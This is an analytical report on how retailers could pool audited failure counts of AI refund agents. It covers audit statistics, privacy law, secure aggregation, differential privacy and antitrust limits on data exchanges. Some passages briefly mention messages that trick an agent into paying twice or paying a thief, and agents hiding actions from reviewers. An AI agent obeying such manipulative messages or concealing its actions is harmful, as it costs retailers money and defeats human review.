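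Audits of an exchange for agents could also be fairly small. Suppose a retailer reports a failure rate of 1% when the true rate is 4%. An auditor who checks 100 of its refunds at random has about a 57% chance of finding four or more errors, compared with only 2% if the true rate were 1%. With a few hundred refunds, the auditor would rarely miss a gap that large.

Confidentiality rules can keep an auditor from seeing the records, though. The transportation department's auditors wanted to know whether airlines' programs had accepted other accidents, but they couldn't see the records because the airlines held them under strict confidentiality terms. An exchange should therefore put the right to audit in its membership agreement before anyone sends data. If an audit finds missing failures, the exchange should usually correct the record and charge the retailer for the audit. Expelling the retailer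 would remove a high failure rate from the pool and make the average too low again.

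## Sharing outcomes without exposing people or trade secrets

An auditor would learn the most if a retailer joining an exchange sent its agent's full logs. But a refund agent's log holds customers' names, addresses, orders and complaints, and sometimes details nobody asked for, such as the illness that made a return late. It also shows which employee approved a bad refund and how long they spent on it. A rival could read the retailer's refund rules, fraud limits and instructions to the agent, and a thief could find the exact message that got the agent to pay twice.

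### Data protection and trade secret law

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, so it doesn't apply to anonymous data. A retailer needs a lawful basis for using personal data, such as a contract with the customer or a legitimate interest that the customer's rights don't outweigh. It must also collect the data for a stated purpose and not reuse them for an incompatible one. Helping other companies judge an AI agent is a different purpose from paying a refund, but the GDPR treats statistical work as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards.

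A log without names can still identify a customer if only one person matches the date, product and amount. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. A transcript without names might be anonymous for an independent exchange that has no realistic way to find the customer, but not for the retailer that sent it. If the exchange only processes the transcript on the retailer's behalf, the transcript remains personal data there too. A contract that forbids members to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB gives it less weight than a legal ban.

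Anonymizing personal data is itself a use of that data, so the retailer needs a lawful basis for it and has to tell customers about it. A retailer that already audits refunds to correct mistakes can probably count them for that purpose on the same basis. Counting them for an exchange is arguably a new purpose, and the retailer should record why it is allowed.

Employees also have rights here. The EDPB gives the example of a car's service record, which becomes personal data if a garage uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. By the same reasoning, if an organization has only one reviewer, the number of errors missed in review is information about that person.

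These rules may change. The draft guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EU is also revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus package. The European Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the current one, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They would add wording on pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces the name. The European Parliament has paused its own talks because its largest group is divided, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, so the current GDPR still applies.

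Trade secret law in both the EU and the United States protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A retailer can share its own secrets, but if it puts its fraud limits in a shared database without confidentiality terms, it could lose that protection. It is not allowed to pass on secrets that its provider or a supplier gave it in confidence. A failure rate could also be a trade secret, so the exchange's contract should cover failure counts as well as logs.

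### How little partial pooling needs

The refund company built its prior from five pairs of numbers, such as 4 failures in 1,000 refunds. Under the binomial model, nothing else in the logs affects the result. To adjust for version and task type, each retailer would send one pair for each combination:

| Version | Task type | Audited refunds | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Ordinary | 1,400 | 14 |
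| Old | Disputed | 60 | 4 |
| New | Ordinary | 500 | 3 |
| New | Disputed | 6 | 1 |

Statisticians already fit models this way. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) presents three hierarchical models, one of which uses only summaries from each site. *Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (2026), however, classifies partial pooling as a method that needs individual records, because the version it tests adjusts for each person's characteristics. Retailers would also need individual records if they wanted to adjust for the exact amount of each refund. They could avoid this by sorting refunds into a few price bands and counting the failures in each.

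### Small groups

The last row of the table shows why sharing counts isn't always safe. Only six customers disputed a refund under the new version, so someone who knows one of them could learn something about that customer's case. If only one retailer has upgraded, every member will also know which retailer the record came from.

An exchange can reduce this risk by publishing a figure only when enough retailers contributed to it, say at least five, and none supplied more than half of the tasks. With only two contributors, each could subtract its own count from the total to find the other's. The exchange can merge cells that are too small, but this hides the rare kinds of refund that a newcomer knows least about.

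Even when every table meets a minimum group size, people can sometimes work out one member's figure by comparing two tables. In an example from the EDPB, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report gives €480,000 for the five on one team. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. An exchange would expose a retailer's figure in the same way if it recalculated and republished an old total after that retailer left.

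Combining several harmless-looking totals can also reveal individual records. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo, 2026) describes a clinic with three patients. The clinic's summaries show that one patient tested positive for COVID-19, one was male, no male tested positive, and nobody used the drive-through. The patients must be a woman who tested positive, a woman who tested negative and a man who tested negative.

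### Federated analysis and secure aggregation

In a federated analysis, as in Sentinel and the FAMOS study, each retailer would keep its logs and send only its counts.

More complex models can work this way too. *BFI* (Pazira, 2026) presents software in which each center fits a model, such as a logistic model, to its own data and sends its estimates and a measure of their precision to a server. The server combines them and can allow for some differences between centers. Hanada and colleagues caution that the guarantees for such methods usually depend on large samples at every center, so a retailer with 50 refunds would do better to send its counts.

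The exchange would still see each retailer's results. Secure aggregation hides them by letting the exchange learn only the sum. Each pair of retailers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose three retailers have 4, 10 and 17 failures. The first and second share the number 300, the first and third share 120, and the second and third share 75. They send

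4 + 300 + 120 = 424

10 − 300 + 75 = −215

17 − 120 − 75 = −178

Each message looks like noise, but they add up to 31, the true total.

Total failures and tasks don't provide enough information for partial pooling. The five retailers together had 100 failures in 5,000 refunds, and the totals would have been the same if each had exactly 20 failures. With the real counts, s is about 98, but with 20 each, the estimated spread is zero and the refund company would pool completely.

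Two more secure sums solve this. Each retailer, with y failures in n tasks, also submits y²/n and n². If K retailers have Y failures in N tasks altogether, and p̄ is Y/N, then

Q = Σ(y²/n) − Y²/N

variance between deployers ≈ [Q − (K − 1)p̄(1 − p̄)] / [N − Σn²/N]

Q measures how far the retailers' rates lie from the average, and the subtraction in the second formula removes the part that chance would produce. For the five retailers, Q is 2.87 − 2, or 0.87, and chance accounts for 4 × 0.0196, or about 0.078. Dividing the remaining 0.792 by 4,000 gives 0.000198, the same variance the refund company found when it could see every record. Dividing Q by p̄(1 − p̄) gives the chi-square of 44 from the test for equal rates.

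The extra sums can help a retailer work out the others' failure counts. If three retailers take part, with 10, 17 and 28 failures in 1,000 refunds each, the first can subtract its own figures from the totals and learn that the other two counts add up to 45 and their squares to 1,073. Only 17 and 28 fit. Even with all five retailers, the one with 4 failures can narrow the other four counts down to eight possible sets. Secure aggregation therefore also needs a minimum group size, preferably larger than five.

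It also rules out testing the model by leaving out each retailer in turn, because comparing the sums with and without a retailer reveals that retailer's count.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record, even by comparing tables, because it adds random noise to the results. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. Whether or not a given record is included, the probability of any result can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. With the most common kind of noise, the standard deviation is

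√2 × Δ/ε

where Δ is the most that one record can change the result. A single refund can change the number of failures by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 failures.

| What the noise protects, at ε = 1 | Noise in the count | Noise in the failure rate, 50 tasks | Noise in the failure rate, 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 1.4 failures | 2.8 percentage points | 0.07 percentage points |
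| A customer with up to 20 tasks | 28 failures | 57 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

With 50 refunds, the noise added to protect even one task is larger than the 2% failure rate the retailers are trying to measure, but with 2,000 refunds the noise hardly matters.

Protecting a customer takes more noise than protecting a single refund, because the noise has to hide all of that customer's refunds at once. The exchange could reduce the noise by counting only each customer's first few refunds, but people who return goods often may bring the harder cases, which the count would then miss. Hiding whether a whole retailer took part would take noise as large as its record. Privacy loss also adds up across releases, so two tables that cover the same refunds, each with an ε of 1, allow a combined ε of 2.

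Each retailer should add noise to its own failure count, calculate y²/n from the noisy count, and submit the result through secure aggregation. With 1,000 refunds each, the typical error in Q is then only about 0.08. That would move the estimate of s by roughly 10%, which is small compared with the range of 25 to 400 that comes from having only five retailers. Noise added directly to the sum of the y²/n terms would have a standard deviation of about 2.8, more than three times the Q of 0.87, because one more failure could change y²/n by almost 2 in the worst case.

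Partial pooling can also reduce the noise needed to protect privacy. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) applies differential privacy to partially pooled estimates. One more failure changes the refund company's pooled estimate by only a third as much as it changes the company's own rate, so publishing the pooled estimate at ε = 1 would require noise of 0.9 points instead of 2.8.

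Shrinking the noisy results can also help. In simulations in *Enhancing Differentially Private Mechanisms via Empirical Bayes* (2026), this sometimes brought noisy counts closer to the true population than the exact sample counts were. It made little difference with ten categories and weaker privacy, so it probably won't help a small exchange much.

### How well private pooling has worked

Without added noise, keeping records separate seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Federated Survival Analysis with Site-Level Heterogeneity Adjustment*, Hyojung Jang (2025) developed a method that pulls sites' estimates towards the overall estimate when they differ by chance, and keeps real differences. In simulations, it was about as accurate as a standard analysis of the pooled records. Jang also applied it to 45,865 patients in a study of childhood obesity.

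Adding noise can be much more costly. Rijhwani (2026), in *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events*, combined secure aggregation with differential privacy, using FDA reports on catheters that remove blood clots. The study sorted 6,491 reports into five kinds of complication and eight groups, seven for individual manufacturers and one for the rest. It then scored how well each model predicted reports held back for testing, with higher scores being better:

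| Model | ε | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rates for all manufacturers | No noise | 2.93 |
| Separate rates for each manufacturer | No noise | 3.19 |
| Separate rates, with noise | 21.6 | 0.47 |
| Separate rates, with noise | 2.1 | −5.78 |
| Separate rates, with noise | 1.0 | −8.43 |

The second row, which Rijhwani presents as a success for federation, is better evidence that manufacturers' records differ, since a central database could also have kept separate rates. The FDA reports don't include the number of procedures either. The study used years of reporting as the exposure instead, so a manufacturer with more sales would appear to have more complications.

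The loss from noise was also larger than necessary. The method made 200 releases, each based on a random twentieth of the reports, and counted every release in full toward the privacy limit. Releasing the complete counts once would have required at most about a twentieth as much noise, relative to the counts, for the same ε. An exchange for agents should therefore release its figures rarely and all at once.

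Hanada and colleagues used a model that partially pools the clinics. Each clinic sends noisy summaries in a single release, including squared totals that provide information about the spread between clinics. In theory, the squared error from the noise falls in proportion to the number of sites. In simulations at one privacy setting, the standard errors were about right with 200 sites but averaged about 1,200 times too large with 20. On real COVID-19 test records for 15,524 patients from 88 clinics, noise increased the standard errors by no more than half.

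That last result depends on a weak privacy guarantee. The researchers calculate ε by multiplying their stated privacy setting by twice the number of variables, so the strictest setting they used on the clinic data, 4, gives an ε of at least 32. At 32, the formal guarantee allows one patient's record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 80 trillion. In simulations at this setting, the researchers' attempts to reconstruct patients' data mostly failed. That is some reassurance, but a cleverer attack might succeed.

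Five retailers would probably do better to give plain counts to an independent operator under a confidentiality agreement than to use any of these systems. The operator could publish only the average and the spread. Secure aggregation is more useful when members can't agree on whom to trust, and adding noise distorts the results least when there are many members with long records.

### What the counts leave out

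None of these methods can show that a count is true. A retailer with 41 failures could report 4, and secure aggregation would make the lie harder to notice because nobody would see the retailer's figure. Software can reject an impossible report, such as one with more failures than tasks, but catching a false but plausible one requires an audit of the retailer's logs.

Counts also don't show why a failure happened. A table might list one double payment but not that the payment system timed out and the agent tried again. The retailer could rebuild the case with an invented customer and order, keep the sequence of tool calls, and share it as a test for other members to run. If the case exposes a security weakness, the retailer should send it to the provider first and share it with the other members once they can protect themselves.

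## Sharing between competitors under antitrust law

The most useful records for the refund company come from retailers that sell similar goods to similar customers, but those retailers are also its closest competitors. Antitrust law, also called competition law, limits what information competitors may share, even if they remove customers' names and never mention prices. The company could instead pool records with a bank or a hospital, but those organizations' agents do different work, so their failure rates would be a poor guide to the failure rate of the company's own agent.

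### How an exchange of data can be illegal

A shop that cuts its prices hopes to win customers before its rivals respond. If rivals can see and match every cut immediately, the shop gains little and may decide not to cut. Prices can then stay high even though nobody has agreed to keep them high. Knowing rivals' costs, sales or plans can weaken competition in the same way.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court may treat an exchange of data as evidence of a secret deal to fix prices, which is illegal whatever the reason for it. Even without such a deal, the agreement to exchange data can itself be illegal. Courts judge it under the rule of reason, which first requires the plaintiff to show that the exchange harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, and the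 plaintiff can reply that a less harmful arrangement would have helped just as much. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

The Supreme Court set the main rules for sharing information between competitors a century ago. In 1921, it ruled against an information exchange among 365 hardwood producers, who reported their sales, prices and stocks in detail while the exchange's manager urged them not to overproduce. In 1925, it allowed makers of maple flooring to pool average costs and past sales, because they named no customers and made the statistics public. In 1969, it ruled against cardboard box makers who told each other the latest price they had quoted. They had never agreed to charge the same price, but a few companies dominated the market and their boxes were much alike.

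Buyers can break the law this way too. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against 14 oil companies that had shared salary data through a consultant. Retailers that told each other what they paid for an agent could similarly hold down its price.

Safety is a weak defense under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defense that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures. Retailers would do better to argue that pooled failure rates help competition by helping buyers see which agents work.

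### The safe harbors that US agencies withdrew

In the 1990s, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would not normally challenge a survey of health-care prices or costs if it met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, using data more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine data from at least five providers, none with more than 25% of the weight, so that no one could identify a provider's figures. Other industries copied these conditions, and companies could rely on them for decades.

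The DOJ withdrew the promise in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. A DOJ official argued that modern software can make old or combined data much more revealing. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had offered some protection to groups with no more than 20% of a market. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* says the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines because they no longer suited modern markets.

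On 23 February 2026, the DOJ and FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance, and the FTC lists information and data sharing among the topics. The agencies acknowledge in their request for comments (DOJ and FTC, 2026) that the 2024 withdrawal of the guidelines left industry without guidance. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

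The old conditions remain a sensible starting point, since the court decisions behind them still stand. But meeting them no longer guarantees that the agencies won't challenge an exchange, and using an outside firm to run the exchange doesn't make it legal. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that turkey producers exchanged confidential prices through a benchmarking service, Agri Stats, and used them to cut supply. DOJ filed a statement in the case in March 2026, without taking a position on who should win.

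### Article 101 in the EU

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's top court held that a single meeting at which rivals reveal their plans can be enough for a concerted practice.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges, such as those about future prices or production, as illegal without proof of harm. For other data, the Commission looks at the likely effects, which depend on how concentrated the market is, how old and detailed the data are, how often companies exchange them and whether the public can see them. The guidelines set no fixed age at which data become safe to share. An exchange that restricts competition can still be legal if it makes companies more efficient, customers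 share the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains.

In 1998, the EU's top court upheld a ban on an information exchange between tractor makers with nearly 90% of the UK market. The makers shared no prices, but the ban was upheld because figures on each maker's sales by local area let a few large rivals track one another. In 2006, the same court was much more favorable to a Spanish register of borrowers' credit histories. It said such a register is generally acceptable if the lending market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't identify one another from the data, and all lenders can join on equal terms. An exchange of agents' failure rates could be much closer to the credit register than to the tractor exchange, provided it leaves out sales.

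### Which data about agents are risky

| Data | What a rival could learn | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Past failures in audited samples, combined across retailers | How well the agent works | Low |
| Recent refund volumes for each retailer | Its sales | Medium to high |
| Review costs and prices paid to the provider | Its costs and bargaining position | High |
| Planned deployments or changes in refund policy | How it will compete next | Highest |
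| Rankings of named providers | Which agent performs best | Low if public and sound, high if buyers act on them together |

The second row is awkward because partial pooling needs the number of tasks as well as the number of failures. If 8% of orders end in a refund, a retailer that reports 1,000 refunds for a month reveals that it took about 12,500 orders. It could instead report the results of a random audit of 400 refunds, whatever its total. Rivals would then learn its failure rate but not its sales. At a failure rate of 2%, chance would typically move the audited figure by 0.7 percentage points, half the spread between the five retailers, so the loss of precision is tolerable.

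Sharing plans is riskier than sharing results. Retailers compete partly on how quickly and generously they pay refunds. If one tells the others that it will keep human review of refunds until summer, they have less reason to offer instant refunds in spring. A working group that meets to define "refunded outside policy" could also end up agreeing on what the policy should be. The group should define the failure as a breach of each retailer's own policy, without trying to set that policy.

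Rankings of providers can help competition, but small differences in failure rates mean little. If two agents had each worked at five different retailers, with the same spread between retailers as in the refund example, their average failure rates would have to differ by roughly two percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If an exchange ranked an agent with a 1.9% failure rate above one with a 2.1% rate, the lower-ranked provider could lose customers for no good reason. The exchange should publish failure rates as ranges, after giving providers a chance to point out errors.

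### Refusing to buy an agent together

Retailers that read the failure rates can each lawfully decide to stop buying an agent, but if they agree with each other to stop, they may have organized a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn without weighing its benefits. The legal risk is greatest when the group controls something the excluded company needs.

Safety standards have led to antitrust cases before. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas association had refused to approve its burner, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead. In a 1988 case, a maker of steel pipe for electrical wiring helped pack a standards meeting with 230 people to keep plastic pipe out of the electrical code. Plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. The company said it was taking part in setting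 safety standards, but the Supreme Court refused it antitrust immunity.

The exchange should therefore publish failure rates and leave out recommendations and lists of approved agents. Members shouldn't discuss what they will buy. Ten retailers might still drop an agent in the same week because they read the same report, and an outsider could mistake that for a boycott. A retailer could show that it decided alone if it had written down beforehand the failure rate at which it would drop an agent.

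### Exemptions for insurance and cybersecurity

Insurers have long shared loss records because a small insurer has too few claims to set premiums from its own data. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurers. The next year Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts the business of insurance from that law to the extent that state law regulates it. The exemption does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation.

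The exemption once also covered the recommended premiums that rating organizations sent to insurers. In 1989, the largest of these organizations, the Insurance Services Office, announced that it would supply expected losses instead and leave insurers to add their own expenses and profit. Congress made a similar distinction in 2021, when it ended most of the exemption for health insurers but kept it for pooling past losses. An exchange for agents could likewise publish failure rates and leave each retailer to add its own costs and set its own threshold. Members could combine the published rates with their own records using the credibility method that insurers use.

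The EU also had an exemption for insurers from 1993 to 2017. Under its last version, the pooled tables could not identify an insurer or suggest a premium, nobody could require insurers to use them, and other insurers had to be able to get them on reasonable terms. The Commission let the exemption expire, so insurers now have to judge for themselves whether they comply with Article 101. Neither exemption would have protected retailers, though insurers that cover AI agents' mistakes in the United States might be able to pool their claims data.

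Cybersecurity offers a more recent model. In 2014, DOJ and the FTC found that companies were afraid to share information about attacks, and announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent such sharing. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats and defenses. The Act might cover a report of a message that tricks an agent into paying a thief, but not a report of an agent's arithmetic mistake.

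That law's protections expire on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. Because the law may lapse, a retailer shouldn't build an exchange that depends on it.

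### The exemption that AI companies want

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies exchange information about six kinds of AI security risk, including help with weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control over an AI system. Companies could also agree to delay an AI system if they notified the Department of Justice first. A company claiming the antitrust exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security.

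Refund errors aren't on the AI bill's list. Hiding actions from reviewers might be, but the bill probably wouldn't protect retailers that pooled records to save on review, because their purpose would be commercial. The bill's exemption for sharing information also excludes boycotts and exchanges of prices or costs. The 2015 cybersecurity law excludes exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans as well, but the AI bill doesn't. Allowing these exchanges makes sense for companies planning a joint delay, but it leaves more room for abuse.

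The bill became part of a larger argument on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. Within a week, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

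Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill before further negotiations. The Trump administration has since called AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI development. Most opposed an exemption but wanted the antitrust agencies to give guidance, for example through DOJ's business review letters, which tell companies whether DOJ expects to challenge a plan.

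### A real barrier or an excuse

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) makes the best case that the antitrust barrier is real. It cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. The Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. In-house lawyers must examine each exchange separately, which discourages busy researchers from asking. Guidance from DOJ and the FTC would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. The article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, but September's lawsuit supports its point about private plaintiffs.

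Others think the companies are exaggerating. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Even a supporter of the bill quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026) says it would take away companies' "excuse for staying silent".

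Both sides are right about different kinds of cooperation. An agreement to delay products directly limits what customers can buy, so a company has good reason to fear a lawsuit. Past failure rates are much safer to share, and the main objections to existing legal routes apply less to them. Just Security points out that a business review letter can take months, which is too slow for an urgent security threat, but retailers planning to exchange failure rates on refunds can wait that long. They could also ask a lawyer whether their exchange is covered by a 1984 law on joint research, since extended to joint production, which limits damages to actual losses for ventures that notify the antitrust agencies. Just Security considers that law unsuitable for AI developers mainly because they need quick, informal contact.

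Removing the legal risk wouldn't by itself make companies share. The 2015 law protected exchanges of cyber threat data, yet the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Hospitals also kept most of their reports out of the national database despite legal privilege. A company that cites antitrust law as its reason for not sharing should be willing to say whether it would share its failure counts if DOJ approved the plan.

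### One design and what it costs

Suppose the retailers give their records to an independent organization and adopt the usual safeguards:

| Safeguard | Concern it answers | Statistical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent holder | Rivals seeing one another's raw records | Members can't check how it classified failures |
| Past data only | Learning what a rival will do next | Little evidence on a new version |
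| At least five members behind each figure | Working out one member's results | Rare refund types and new versions drop out |
| No named members in reports | Tracking a particular rival | Newcomers can't pick the retailers most like them |
| Open membership | Shutting out competitors | More varied members, so each record says less about the others |

The holder can recover some of what members lose. It can test how well the other records predict each retailer's failures and publish the results without names. It can also adjust for traits such as the share of disputed returns before it publishes an average and a spread. The US nuclear industry already does roughly this, publishing averages and restricting access to plant records.

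Delay is the hardest drawback to avoid. If the provider replaces its agent every six months and the exchange waits three months to publish, each version will be halfway through its period of use before anyone sees its failure rate. The three-month rule came from surveys of prices and costs, which reveal more about what a rival will do next than failure rates do, so a one-month delay may be defensible here. The exchange could send out technical descriptions of severe failures immediately, provided they omit volumes and plans.

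The old 25% limit restricts the statistics less than it seems to. If one retailer audits 10,000 refunds and four others audit 1,000 each, the large one supplies 71% of the tasks. But an average that accounts for variation between retailers, like the one the oil industry's OREDA project uses, gives it only about 21% of the weight. That average would meet the limit, and it is also the one a newcomer needs. The exchange would still need its checks on small groups.

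Open membership conflicts with the simplest answer to free riding, which is to let only contributors use the pool, because a new shop has no record to contribute. The exchange could admit a new shop if it promises to report its first audited refunds, and charge every member fees in proportion to its size. Open membership would also make the members more varied. If s fell from 100 to 20, the other retailers' records would provide only about as much evidence as 20 of a newcomer's own refunds, so the holder should estimate the spread separately for each trade once that trade has enough members.
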